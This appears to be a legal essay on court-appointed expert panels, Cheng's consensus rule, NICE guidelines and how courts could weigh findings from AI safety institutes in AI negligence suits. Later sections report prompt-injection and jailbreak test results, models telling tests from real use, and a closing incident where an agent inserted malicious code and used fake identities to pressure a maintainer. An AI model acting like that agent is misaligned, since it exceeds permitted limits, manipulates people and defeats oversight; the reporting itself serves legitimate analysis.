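Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint an expert witness, who must agree to serve and whom either side may question under oath. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes the rule's most ambitious use, by Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the pretrial stage of the federal breast implant lawsuits. There were more than 27,000 of these lawsuits by October 1999, and many of the women alleged that silicone gel had caused diseases of the immune system or connective tissue, such as lupus.

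The claimants' lawyers asked for a national panel in 1996, partly because they feared that local judges would use panels of their own to keep the claims from reaching juries. One manufacturer had proposed a panel two years earlier, but the defendants now objected. Pointer wondered in a footnote whether they were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit" or were worried about impartial experts.

Six people recruited the panel over six months. They spoke to hundreds of scientists and spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. They rejected anyone who had studied breast implants, taken a public position on the dispute or worked for a party to it. One candidate said on the telephone that he had no conflicts, but when he had to sign a form, he revealed that a defendant had recently paid him a five-figure sum to testify. The four scientists eventually appointed, all of whom had refused at least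 once, were an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist (a specialist in diseases of the joints and connective tissue).

Pointer asked them whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen these diseases. He also asked whether a qualified scientist who disagreed with them would be expressing "legitimate and responsible disagreement within your profession". An English judge applying *Bolam* would ask a very similar question about a defendant's experts.

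In November 1998 all four scientists answered no to the first question. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue disease. The immunologist criticised the design of many of the studies, and the rheumatologist noted that many of the women's symptoms are common in the general population. One claimants' lawyer complained that Pointer had let the scientists use their own fields' standard of proof, which is stricter than "more likely than not". The objection is sound in principle, because a claim can be probable without being scientifically established. But the stricter standard probably made little difference here, because the epidemiologist found no association.

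### Cross-examination

The scientists had expected their report to be judged on its merits, but lawyers questioned them under oath in February 1999 and again for eight consecutive days in April, on video, so that courts around the country could use the recordings. Pointer ruled that the panel members' notes and conversations with each other were not automatically confidential, though one scientist objected that her notes were her intellectual property.

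The claimants' lawyers found that a panel member had raised money for a medical conference from companies in the litigation. The scientist had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one defendant but not $500 from another, which had also paid the scientist $750 to attend a half-day meeting. None of this concerned breast implants. Pointer found no bias and refused to remove the scientist, but he let the lawyers ask about it at length. The scientist threatened to resign but answered every question.

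Pointer blamed a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise the research, and lawyers, who also want to know who paid the researcher. He seems to have been right that the payments were too small and too remote to discredit the panel's findings, and that jurors were still entitled to hear about them. If nobody may question a neutral expert, the expert's testimony is not much more useful than a document.

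### What the panel changed

The panel cost about $940,000, and the lawyers who represented its members cost at least another $1.16 million, for a total of roughly $78 for each of the 27,000 cases. Judge Robert Jones of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon had appointed four scientists to advise him privately on about 70 cases. They took four months and cost $76,000, or about $1,100 a case. Because the advisers were not witnesses, the parties had only a limited opportunity to question them. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1996), Jones excluded the claimants' evidence that implants caused these diseases, although his own epidemiologist had thought the methods of the claimants' epidemiologists were generally sound.

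Sanders and Kaye (1997), in *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants*, noted that Jones's ruling left other courts free to reach a different result with different advisers. They expected Pointer's national panel to have more influence, and it did. Two New York judges had postponed their rulings until it reported, and Jones suspended the effect of his. Hooper and colleagues report that the panel's conclusions drove claims for these diseases out of the settlement process and reduced the amounts paid. The effect on trials is much harder to measure. The videos were still unfinished in March 2001, by which time most cases had settled, and lawyers on both sides thought the written report would rarely be admissible without a witness.

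Congress had meanwhile requested a study from the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences. *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman, 1999) also found no convincing evidence that implants cause these diseases, which closely matched both court panels' conclusions, according to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*. CancerNetwork's *IOM Finds No Link Between Silicone Implants and Cancer* adds that the study found no link with breast cancer either. The Institute also examined ruptures, hardening and other local damage. Pointer had told his panel to leave out purely local complications, so the Institute's report would have been more useful than the panel's to a woman whose implant had ruptured.

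The agreement between these bodies is reassuring, but they reviewed many of the same studies, and the Institute's committee had access to the panel's report. Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that the Institute's conclusions on autoimmune disease rested on only 17 studies of patients, and that manufacturers or plastic surgeons had funded nearly all of them. The studies may still be correct, but choosing neutral reviewers cannot remove a bias in the research they review. AI has the same problem because developers design most of the safety tests.

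### Which model suits AI

Like the Institute of Medicine's study, the International AI Safety Report covers a wide field, costs the parties nothing, and is available before anyone sues. But it was not written for a particular lawsuit, so an expert has to connect it to the case. PCAST wrote with courts in mind and addressed the legal question much more directly, yet judges could still treat its conclusions as one opinion among several.

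A court can put its exact questions to a panel like Pointer's, and the parties can cross-examine the members. Such a panel suits a large group of similar claims. If thousands of people alleged that one company's chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, a single panel could report on whether such conversations cause harm and which safeguards worked. A $2 million panel would make no sense for one business suing over one cyberattack. A single court-appointed expert would be more realistic, and English judges can already order the parties to share one.

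Delay is less of an objection to court-appointed panels than it looks. Pointer's panel took three years from selection to testimony, but a wait like that does not change what a reasonable developer would have known at the time of the disputed conduct.

The wording of the question put to the panel would matter more. Pointer asked about causation, which scientists study. The judge or jury decides whether a developer was careless, so the court could instead ask the panel which dangers specialists knew about on the release date, which precautions were available, how well each one worked and what it cost. It could also ask Pointer's question about responsible disagreement. A panel could answer all of these from evidence.

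Few AISI or CAISI staff would pass the screening that Pointer's recruiters used for such a panel. Many have tested the defendants' models or published conclusions about them, and their employers depend on developers for access. CAISI's staff would also need the Commerce Department's permission to testify. Both institutes might prefer that their staff not serve. In Oregon, one candidate withdrew after two federal health agencies that had supported his research proposal on silicone discouraged him from taking part. AISI keeps the details of its testing methods confidential, and cross-examination of the kind Pointer allowed could force its staff to reveal them.

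A court that applied the same rules to AI safety researchers might find nobody eligible, since the field is small and many of them have worked for developers or accepted their funding. Pointer's recruiters dealt with a similar shortage by choosing people from neighbouring fields, such as an epidemiologist who knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the research on implants. An AI panel could include a statistician, a computer security specialist and an engineer who had investigated failures in other safety-critical software. The institutes could suggest names, as a staff member of the National Academy of Sciences did for the implant panel, and their testers could explain their published results to the panel without joining it.

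## Whether courts should defer to expert consensus

A jury that hears from a neutral panel is still free to disagree with it. Edward Cheng, a Vanderbilt law professor with a doctorate in statistics, would remove that freedom wherever the scientists in a field agree. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) proposes ending the *Daubert* screening of expert witnesses and changing the question that jurors answer.

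In a lawsuit over a drug, jurors now decide whether the drug causes the disease. Cheng would have them decide instead whether the scientific community believes that it does. If they found that the community believes this, the law would treat causation as proved, and jurors would have to accept it even if they found a dissenting witness more convincing.

In 1901, Learned Hand pointed out that courts call experts because jurors do not understand the subject, then ask the same jurors to choose between the experts. Cheng thinks a few days of testimony cannot make anyone competent to choose, and some evidence supports him. In one experiment, judges admitted expert testimony at the same rate whether or not the study behind it was sound. Mock jurors noticed when a study lacked a control group but tended to miss confounding.

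Cheng also gives the example of a man who sued after having a heart attack while wearing a nicotine patch. His expert was Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago. The trial judge excluded Fozzard's testimony as unscientific, and the appeal court agreed in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. Cheng finds it bizarre for a lawyer to correct a cardiologist on cardiology. But Cheng's own rule might not have helped the man either, because Fozzard's personal opinion would have counted only as evidence of what other cardiologists believed.

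The law has occasionally made jurors defer to expert consensus. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was a child's father although blood tests had ruled him out, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. After an outcry, the body that drafts model state laws wrote one making the tests decisive if all the experts concluded that the man was not the father.

### What would count as consensus

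Cheng uses "consensus" to mean something between a bare majority and unanimity. A view can be the consensus even if some experts reject it, as long as reasonable experts on both sides would acknowledge it as their community's position. He sets no percentage, because the parties would manipulate it.

Witnesses could report what their colleagues believe. Cheng would also accept statements by expert organisations, such as the reports of the IPCC and the US National Research Council, and systematic reviews of medical research. He allows textbooks and analyses by a few authors, though he thinks these are more likely to be biased. He has also suggested studying which papers cite which. Others have suggested having two researchers with opposing views write down what they agree on.

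An official report would therefore be evidence of what experts believe, and the jury would decide whether it represented their views accurately. That would be easy for the IPCC's main findings. It would have been much harder in the Roundup trials, where IARC and the EPA disagreed about glyphosate. If jurors found no consensus, they would decide the scientific question themselves, as they do now. Cheng would still want them to choose a position that some group of experts holds rather than invent their own.

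A report can also end a consensus without creating a new one. Cheng thinks the 2009 and 2016 reviews of forensic science did this. In his view, courts no longer owed the traditional examiners deference once scientists outside the crime laboratories had published serious criticisms. But he does not think judges should exclude the examiners' evidence, because the critics had not yet persuaded the field.

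Cheng's rule covers only questions of fact. Whether a manufacturer could have known about a danger from the data available at the time is a question of fact, so jurors would have to follow an expert consensus. Whether the manufacturer was negligent, or should have done more testing, involves a judgment about costs and values, which Cheng leaves to the jury. Hand's two opinions are consistent for the same reason. He doubted that jurors could choose between experts, but he insisted that courts must decide what care the law requires.

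### Can outsiders tell what a field believes?

Cheng writes that a layperson is "perfectly competent" to work out what a community of experts thinks. The sociologist Robert Evans disagrees in a reply also called *The Consensus Rule* (2022). He points out that the amount of agreement depends on how a lawyer words the claim. For example, scientists who agree that a disease is more common among people exposed to a chemical may disagree about whether the chemical causes it. The consensus in one field may also contradict the consensus in another, and people with long practical experience may know things that no scientist has studied.

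Evans notes that jurors who heard two witnesses disagree about the state of a field would decide which one to trust by relying on the everyday skills people use to spot liars, such as watching how a witness behaves. Cheng considers those skills unreliable for judging experts, but thinks they work well enough when the witness is only reporting what colleagues believe. Evans replies that an outsider cannot see how a field is organised or whose opinion counts in it.

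Cheng seems to have overstated a consensus himself, which supports Evans. Many researchers treat a result as significant only if its p-value, a statistical measure, is below 0.05. Cheng wrote that "statisticians have now concluded" that this threshold distorts more than it helps. In *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman, who also criticises IARC, objects that the statement Cheng cited did not go that far, and that in 2021 a task force of the American Statistical Association endorsed a continued role for significance testing. If someone with a doctorate in statistics can overstate agreement among statisticians, a juror who has listened to two paid witnesses could easily do the same.

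Evans would have the judge assess expert consensus at a hearing before trial. If the judge found a strong consensus on a fact, the jury would have to accept it, and neither side could call witnesses to dispute it. If the agreement was partial, as it is on fingerprints, the judge would describe the disagreement to the jury and indicate how much weight each side's experts deserved. A witness whose claims had no support in any credible field could not testify as an expert.

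*Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) develops this proposal. Sociologists who study a field could testify at the hearing alongside its scientists. If the judge found no consensus, the ordinary *Daubert* screening would apply, so a scientist with a new but well-supported theory might still testify before the jury.

They argue that judges, unlike jurors, get better at this with practice. A juror may meet expert witnesses once in a lifetime, while a judge meets them for years and can learn to recognise fringe science. They cite a study of Finnish judges who repeatedly heard disputed medical cases. Such experience would help much less in the first lawsuits over advanced AI, because no judge will have heard many of them. A judge could still have learned some general lessons elsewhere, such as asking how an organisation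 chose the people who wrote its statement.

### When the consensus is weak

Schachtman objects to any deference to expert consensus because he cares whether the evidence supports a conclusion, not how many experts accept it. In 1997 IARC classified crystalline silica, a dust that miners and stonecutters breathe, as a known human carcinogen. A member of the working group later wrote that the decision had been difficult and not unanimous, and that the group would probably not have reached it if nobody had explained that it was identifying a hazard and not a risk. Within months, according to Schachtman, American regulators were treating silica as an established lung cancer risk, although no new research had appeared.

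The silica case is a good argument for letting lawyers question how a committee reached its conclusion. Schachtman's other main example is less convincing. In 2007 an analysis combining several studies linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, and lawsuits followed within hours. Schachtman writes that a large clinical trial later cleared the drug. But the figures he gives for heart attacks are consistent with anything from a 20% lower rate to a 63% higher one, so the trial did not rule out a substantial danger.

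He also shows that a genuine consensus may be too general to decide a case. Everyone accepts that heavy exposure to benzene at work can cause one type of leukaemia, but that did not settle whether the traces of benzene in a brand of bottled water could cause cancer. In an AI case, agreement that language models can help hackers would not settle whether a particular model helped a particular hacker.

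As its title suggests, *Embracing Deference* (2023), which Cheng wrote with Currier and Hampton, still supports deference. In *Consensus Rule*, Schachtman quotes Cheng's continued view that "Daubert has it all wrong" and complains that this assumes what it needs to prove. Schachtman concedes that many judges and jurors struggle with science, but his solution is to use specially trained judges, like those who often hear patent and commercial disputes.

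In his 2022 article, Cheng had already replied to the objection that experts can be wrong together. Doctors ridiculed the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, for example, but the two scientists behind it later won a Nobel Prize. Cheng argues that most rejected theories stay rejected, and that a jury with two weeks to decide has little chance of picking out the exception. He also would not let judges ignore a consensus that looks obviously bad to them. He notes that in other fields, people who are allowed to override a statistical rule in special cases usually find too many special cases and do worse than the rule.

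That is a fair point about jurors, but it does not help with a committee whose members barely agreed. Caudill and colleagues give a better answer to Schachtman: a party must be free to challenge a claimed consensus, including by showing that it rests on suspect data. However, the judge would then still have to look at some of the science.

### A disputed practice: publishing a model's weights

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that can break into weakly defended networks. A criminal removes the model's safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, arguing that the company should have offered the model only through an interface it controlled, where it could have watched for misuse and blocked the criminal's account.

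Under Cheng's rule, nobody could ask the experts whether publishing the weights was careless, so the hospital would have to break the dispute into smaller questions.

| Question | Experts to ask | Follow a consensus? |
|---|---|---|
| Can users remove the safeguards once they have the weights? | Machine learning researchers | Yes |
| Can criminals do more with this model than with tools they already had? | Computer security specialists | Yes |
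| Could the company have known this when it published? | Both groups | Yes |
| How many attacks would controlled access have prevented? | Security specialists and people who run such interfaces | Yes |
| Was that worth the cost to the company and to users of open models? | None; the jury decides | No |

The first question should be easy to answer, because researchers have stripped the safeguards from many open models. The second shows why Evans worries about wording. Specialists might readily agree that the model can attack a simulated network, but fewer would agree that it made real attacks on hospitals more common, which is closer to what the hospital has to prove.

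The lawyers would also argue about whom to ask. AI safety researchers, developers of open models and the staff who defend hospital networks might each answer the second question differently. Many AI safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried about dangerous models, so a court should not give much weight to their agreement about the danger. People who build open models may lean the other way for equally understandable reasons. The hospital's security staff may never have published a paper, but they know what attackers try, and Evans would probably want the judge to hear them.

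The court could turn to the International AI Safety Report. Because of the report's disclaimers, a party would need a witness to testify that a passage reflects what the field believes. A party relying on the UN panel's report would also need a witness, because the panel claims a consensus only among its own members.

If a synthesis report records that experts disagree, the result depends on whose proposal the court follows. Under Cheng's rule, the jury would choose between the experts' positions. Evans would have the judge explain the disagreement, and Caudill and colleagues would have the court return to *Daubert*. Under any of these proposals, the report would help the court distinguish real disagreement from one that a party's lawyers had created by hiring an unusual witness.

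The disagreement also has to be about the question before the court. The company could not cite experts' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress as evidence that they disagree about whether its existing model can break into a hospital's network.

### Agreeing on the danger but not on the precaution

Experts can agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they all think that publishing an AI model's weights creates a 2% chance of an attack costing £10 million, an expected loss of £200,000. Controlled access would cost the company £120,000. An expert who thinks controlled access would prevent three quarters of the expected loss, or £150,000, will probably recommend it. Another who thinks it would prevent only half, or £100,000, may not.

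Their disagreement is about a fact, so research could settle it. But even if both came to accept the lower figure, they could still disagree about whether the company should spend £120,000 to save strangers £100,000, perhaps because one of them thinks a business should pay more to avoid harming people who never agreed to the risk. More research on AI would not settle that disagreement, and no consensus among computer scientists should bind a jury on it.

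Cheng makes the same division with climate change: scientists determine whether human activity is causing it, and citizens decide whether preventing it is worth the cost. But he says little about how well a precaution works, which is also a factual question and one that courts can get wrong. Research he cites from after the Washington Supreme Court's glaucoma ruling found that testing people under 40 produced many false alarms and raised costs without a matching fall in disease.

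At present, a court hearing an AI case would find much more official material on dangers than on precautions. A claimant who proves that everyone recognised a danger has much of what she needs to show foreseeability, but she still needs evidence that a particular safeguard would have reduced the danger.

### A minority can be enough in England

Cheng's rule would make courts follow the experts as a whole on facts, but not on what precautions the defendant should have taken. On that question *Bolam*, if it covers AI developers at all, lets an English judge accept the practice of a minority of experts.

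A responsible body of medical opinion can be a very small minority. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), a patient sued a spinal surgeon who had operated on her when most surgeons would not have. The evidence was that about eleven of the country's more than a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons might have operated. The Court of Appeal held that they could still be a responsible body of opinion.

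American medical cases traditionally worked similarly, and Cheng cites them as a precedent for his rule. Jurors decided whether a doctor had followed accepted practice, not whether the practice was sensible, though some states have since moved to an ordinary standard of reasonable care. These cases fit his theory less well than he suggests, because accepted practice includes doctors' views about which risks are worth taking.

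A synthesis report that records a disagreement over a practice could help an English defendant by suggesting that a second body of opinion exists. But a judge should look closely at who disagrees and about what. The fact that some experts favour open models does not show that any competent developer would have published the model in dispute, given its abilities, without first trying controlled access.

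The same report could help a claimant if it showed that the defendant's practice had no reasoned support. Under *Bolitho*, the judge has to examine the minority's reasons. Suppose a developer's experts testify that testing a model once before release is enough, because a dangerous model would fail the test. If those experts had not considered the International AI Safety Report's warning about models that can tell tests from real use, their opinion would have a serious gap.

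They might reply that the developer also monitored the model after release and could switch it off. A judge would probably have to accept that reasoned answer, even if most specialists wanted more tests. But a developer that had published the model's weights could not give this answer, because it could not switch off other people's copies. The claimant would then have a good argument that the practice could not be logically defended, however many experts had supported it.

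### How judges treat NICE guidelines

English judges have had to decide what an official recommendation adds to this test. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes treatment guidelines for the National Health Service. Its committees, which include doctors and patients, review research on how well treatments work and whether they are worth the money. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the guidelines contain recommendations for practitioners. If any official document could set the standard of care by itself, a NICE guideline would be a strong candidate.

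In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a surgeon had used keyhole surgery to wash out and clean a patient's arthritic knee. A NICE guideline advised against offering that operation for osteoarthritis unless the knee had a clear history of locking. The patient argued that the surgeon was negligent to depart from the guideline. In the High Court, Mr Justice Birss rejected the argument and dismissed the appeal. He thought a doctor who departs from a NICE guideline will probably need to explain why, but the departure does not prove negligence.

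Mrs Justice Lambert took a similar approach in *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a claim about a brain injury at birth. She considered the national guideline on monitoring a baby's heartbeat together with the expert evidence, and did not let the guideline replace clinical judgment. NICE likewise tells professionals to take the recommendations in its guidelines fully into account, but says they do not override the responsibility to make decisions suited to the individual patient.

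This approach is sensible, partly because NICE may advise against a treatment on the grounds that the health service could help more patients by spending the money elsewhere. A surgeon who offers that treatment anyway may be wasting money, but that does not make the surgeon careless. A judge therefore needs to know the reason for a recommendation before treating a departure from it as a sign of negligence.

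In practice, a guideline can still help a claimant a good deal, because a doctor who departed from it has to give a reason, which the claimant's expert can attack. A surgeon who explains that the patient's symptoms were unusual is in a much better position than one who never read the guideline. A doctor who followed the guideline will usually have a strong defence, because the committee's support is good evidence that responsible practitioners accept the treatment.

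An English judge could use NIST's draft on misuse in the same way, because it addresses developers directly. The judge could fairly ask a company why it published dangerous weights without first trying a controlled interface. The judge should expect less of an explanation than from a surgeon who ignored NICE guidance, because the NIST document is a cautiously worded American draft. The International AI Safety Report would give the judge even less reason to demand an explanation, because it recommends no particular practice for developers to follow.

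## How independent the AI bodies are

Judges take NICE guidelines seriously partly because the committees that write them have nothing to gain from a lawsuit. AISI and CAISI also have no client in a negligence claim. But both belong to governments that want AI to bring economic growth, and both rely on developers to let them test models before release. A lawyer could use either fact to argue that the institutes' findings deserve little weight or, in an American court, that they are too untrustworthy to admit.

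### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks of AI and advise on reducing them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still test systems for safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

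CAISI's new name does not change its test results, but its list of duties gives a lawyer more grounds to question its independence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing, guidance, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese developer could read the last two to a jury, as could a claimant whose American opponent relied on a favourable CAISI result.

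CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. The director of NIST took over as acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

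Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing the news site The Information, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI in the spring. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House to work under them. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

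On 8 November, an Associated Press account in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials, who would not be named, as saying that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

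None of these accounts describes an official changing a test result, which is the best reply to the charge of political direction. A judge should not exclude a benchmark score merely because the tester's boss has moved to another office. But the informal arrangement would cause difficulty in court, because if nobody has written down who may approve or stop a report, a party cannot easily show that its authors were free to publish what they found.

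### A halt with exceptions

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but exactly when it stopped is unclear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June. The Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the president's June order on AI security. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in *CAISI Letter* on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

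CAISI published two more assessments after the June instruction. Its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came out on 17 July (NIST (2026)). Its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August, came out on 23 July. So the instruction either allowed exceptions or took time to have its full effect. Telling a court that CAISI published nothing after June would be wrong, although it had stopped publishing by early November.

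Both July reports were about Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison. CAISI had become more selective even in what it published about Chinese models. Khanna complained in August that it no longer published its results on propaganda and censorship, although studying them was one of its tasks under the president's own AI Action Plan.

Selective publication can mislead a court even if every published figure is correct. Suppose CAISI tested ten American and ten Chinese models, found serious weaknesses in four of each, and published only the Chinese results. A lawyer could truthfully say that all CAISI's published warnings were about Chinese models, and a juror might conclude that American ones were safe. There is no evidence that officials have done this. But outsiders cannot check while the reports are on hold, so the lack of a published CAISI warning about a model should not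 count in its developer's favor.

### "American AI dominates"

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how a politician's summary can differ from the measurements. In NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

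CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The lead is clear, but "dominates" is a strong word for it.

The security results were much more one-sided. The testers planted malicious instructions to divert AI agents from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents on leading American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

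Those figures are good evidence against DeepSeek, but they provide very little evidence about "foreign AI" as a whole, because CAISI tested one Chinese company against two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic. A French model might have done better or worse than any of them.

Politics also influenced what CAISI measured. The Action Plan required it to look for Chinese Communist Party talking points, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. Even if the testers counted perfectly, a test for Chinese propaganda will nearly always make Chinese models look worse, and a test for American propaganda would probably do the same to American models.

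A judge can deal with most of this by separating the measurements from the commentary, as the trial judge in *Beech* did when he let the jury see only parts of the Navy's crash report. The judge could admit the 94% figure and exclude Lutnick's remarks, unless DeepSeek wanted the jury to hear them as evidence of bias. Because the weights of the models CAISI tested are public, DeepSeek's own expert could also run the common jailbreak and check the figure, which would be a better response than complaining about Lutnick.

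### AISI moves to the Cabinet Office

AISI has moved closer to the head of government too. It belonged to the UK's science and technology department until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government transferred it to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. In September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, AISI's newly appointed Vice-Chair, would also be the Taskforce's security adviser (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

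One person therefore helps lead the body that tests AI and advises the team that promotes it. A lawyer could suggest that this discourages the body from reporting bad news about AI. Disruption may be the more immediate danger. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up AISI's old department would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

The move probably matters less than it sounds, because AISI's old department was also supposed to help British science and business grow. AISI has also kept publishing, including results that no developer would want to advertise. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. As long as AISI keeps publishing such findings, a judge has better grounds for trusting its independence than CAISI's.

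### Testing by permission

AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. CAISI works in a similar way. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that details of the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, and it was unclear why.

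A company that dislikes its test results can refuse to hand over its next model. A tester worried about this may soften its report or delay it until the company has fixed the problem. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If developers come to see AISI as a regulator, they may share less with it unless Parliament gives it the power to compel them.

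AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show what a voluntary arrangement can achieve and where it falls short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that drew forbidden hacking help from the model on every malicious query in the test. AISI published this result even though it was embarrassing for OpenAI. But OpenAI had supplied the queries, and after it updated its safeguards, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. If OpenAI told a court that AISI had tested its safeguards, the claimant should ask which version AISI tested.

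Access also limited the Kimi K3 assessment. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. Testers no longer depend on the developer in this way once it publishes the weights, since anyone with enough computing power can then run the tests. The institutes' findings are therefore easier to defend as independent for open-weight models than for closed ones, which are most of what the largest American developers sell.

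An opposing party may also complain that it cannot examine AISI's confidential methods or CAISI's private benchmarks. The scheme under the June executive order is even more secretive. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

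Some secrecy is justified, because detailed results might help attackers and developers who want to inflate their scores. Plenty of the material is open, however. ExploitBench is public, and AISI gives away the software it uses to run evaluations.

If some tests remain secret, a judge could let one expert from each side see them under an order not to disclose them, as courts already do with trade secrets. But the institutes would have to cooperate, and the Commerce Department's lawyers can refuse requests for CAISI's documents. If a party relies on a secret test that its opponent has had no chance to examine, the judge should give the result much less weight.

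### Agreement between related bodies

A claimant might tell the court that AISI, CAISI and the International AI Safety Report all reached the same conclusion. The three have worked together for years, so this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent bodies would be. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and make it easier for staff to move between the institutes. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI also coordinated the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2024 and still provided most of its secretariat in 2026.

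Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a model can carry out a certain attack. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both are wrong is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Now suppose they run the same test. There is a 6% chance that a flaw in its design misleads both of them and, if the design is sound, a 4% chance that each makes a mistake of its own. Each is still wrong about 10% of the time, but the chance that both are wrong is now

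0.06 + 0.94 × 0.04² ≈ 6%.

In this hypothetical example, the second institute's agreement reduces the chance of error from 10% to 6%, rather than to 1%. Agreement between two testers reduces the chance of error less whenever they share a method. The joint Kimi K3 assessment is therefore best treated as one piece of evidence, though the second institute's involvement may add some value, because each government would have a reason to object if the other tried to soften the text.

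The institutes don't always work together, and their separate results can differ. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models across five fields. AISI tested its hacking ability and found it about as good as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. But hacking was one of DeepSeek's weakest fields in CAISI's tests, so one would expect the gap in hacking alone to be longer than eight months. Perhaps the two institutes used different tasks or compared DeepSeek with different models.

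A cross-examiner could exploit that discrepancy, but it also suggests that the institutes are independent. AISI evidently did not copy CAISI's answer, and its figure was more favorable to a Chinese company than CAISI's. When the two institutes use different tests and still agree, a court can reasonably treat the agreement as confirmation.

### The incident during AISI's tests

In late July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack a simulated network. It had given them access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. An OpenAI model took two of those actions and Mythos 5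 took the rest. AISI has found no evidence that anyone suffered real harm.

A negligence claim requires harm. If a similar incident did cause damage, the victim could consider suing both the developer and the institute. AISI has already acknowledged several facts that a claimant would want to prove. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs it also set up the task incorrectly, so the agent treated going outside the permitted limits as the only way to succeed.

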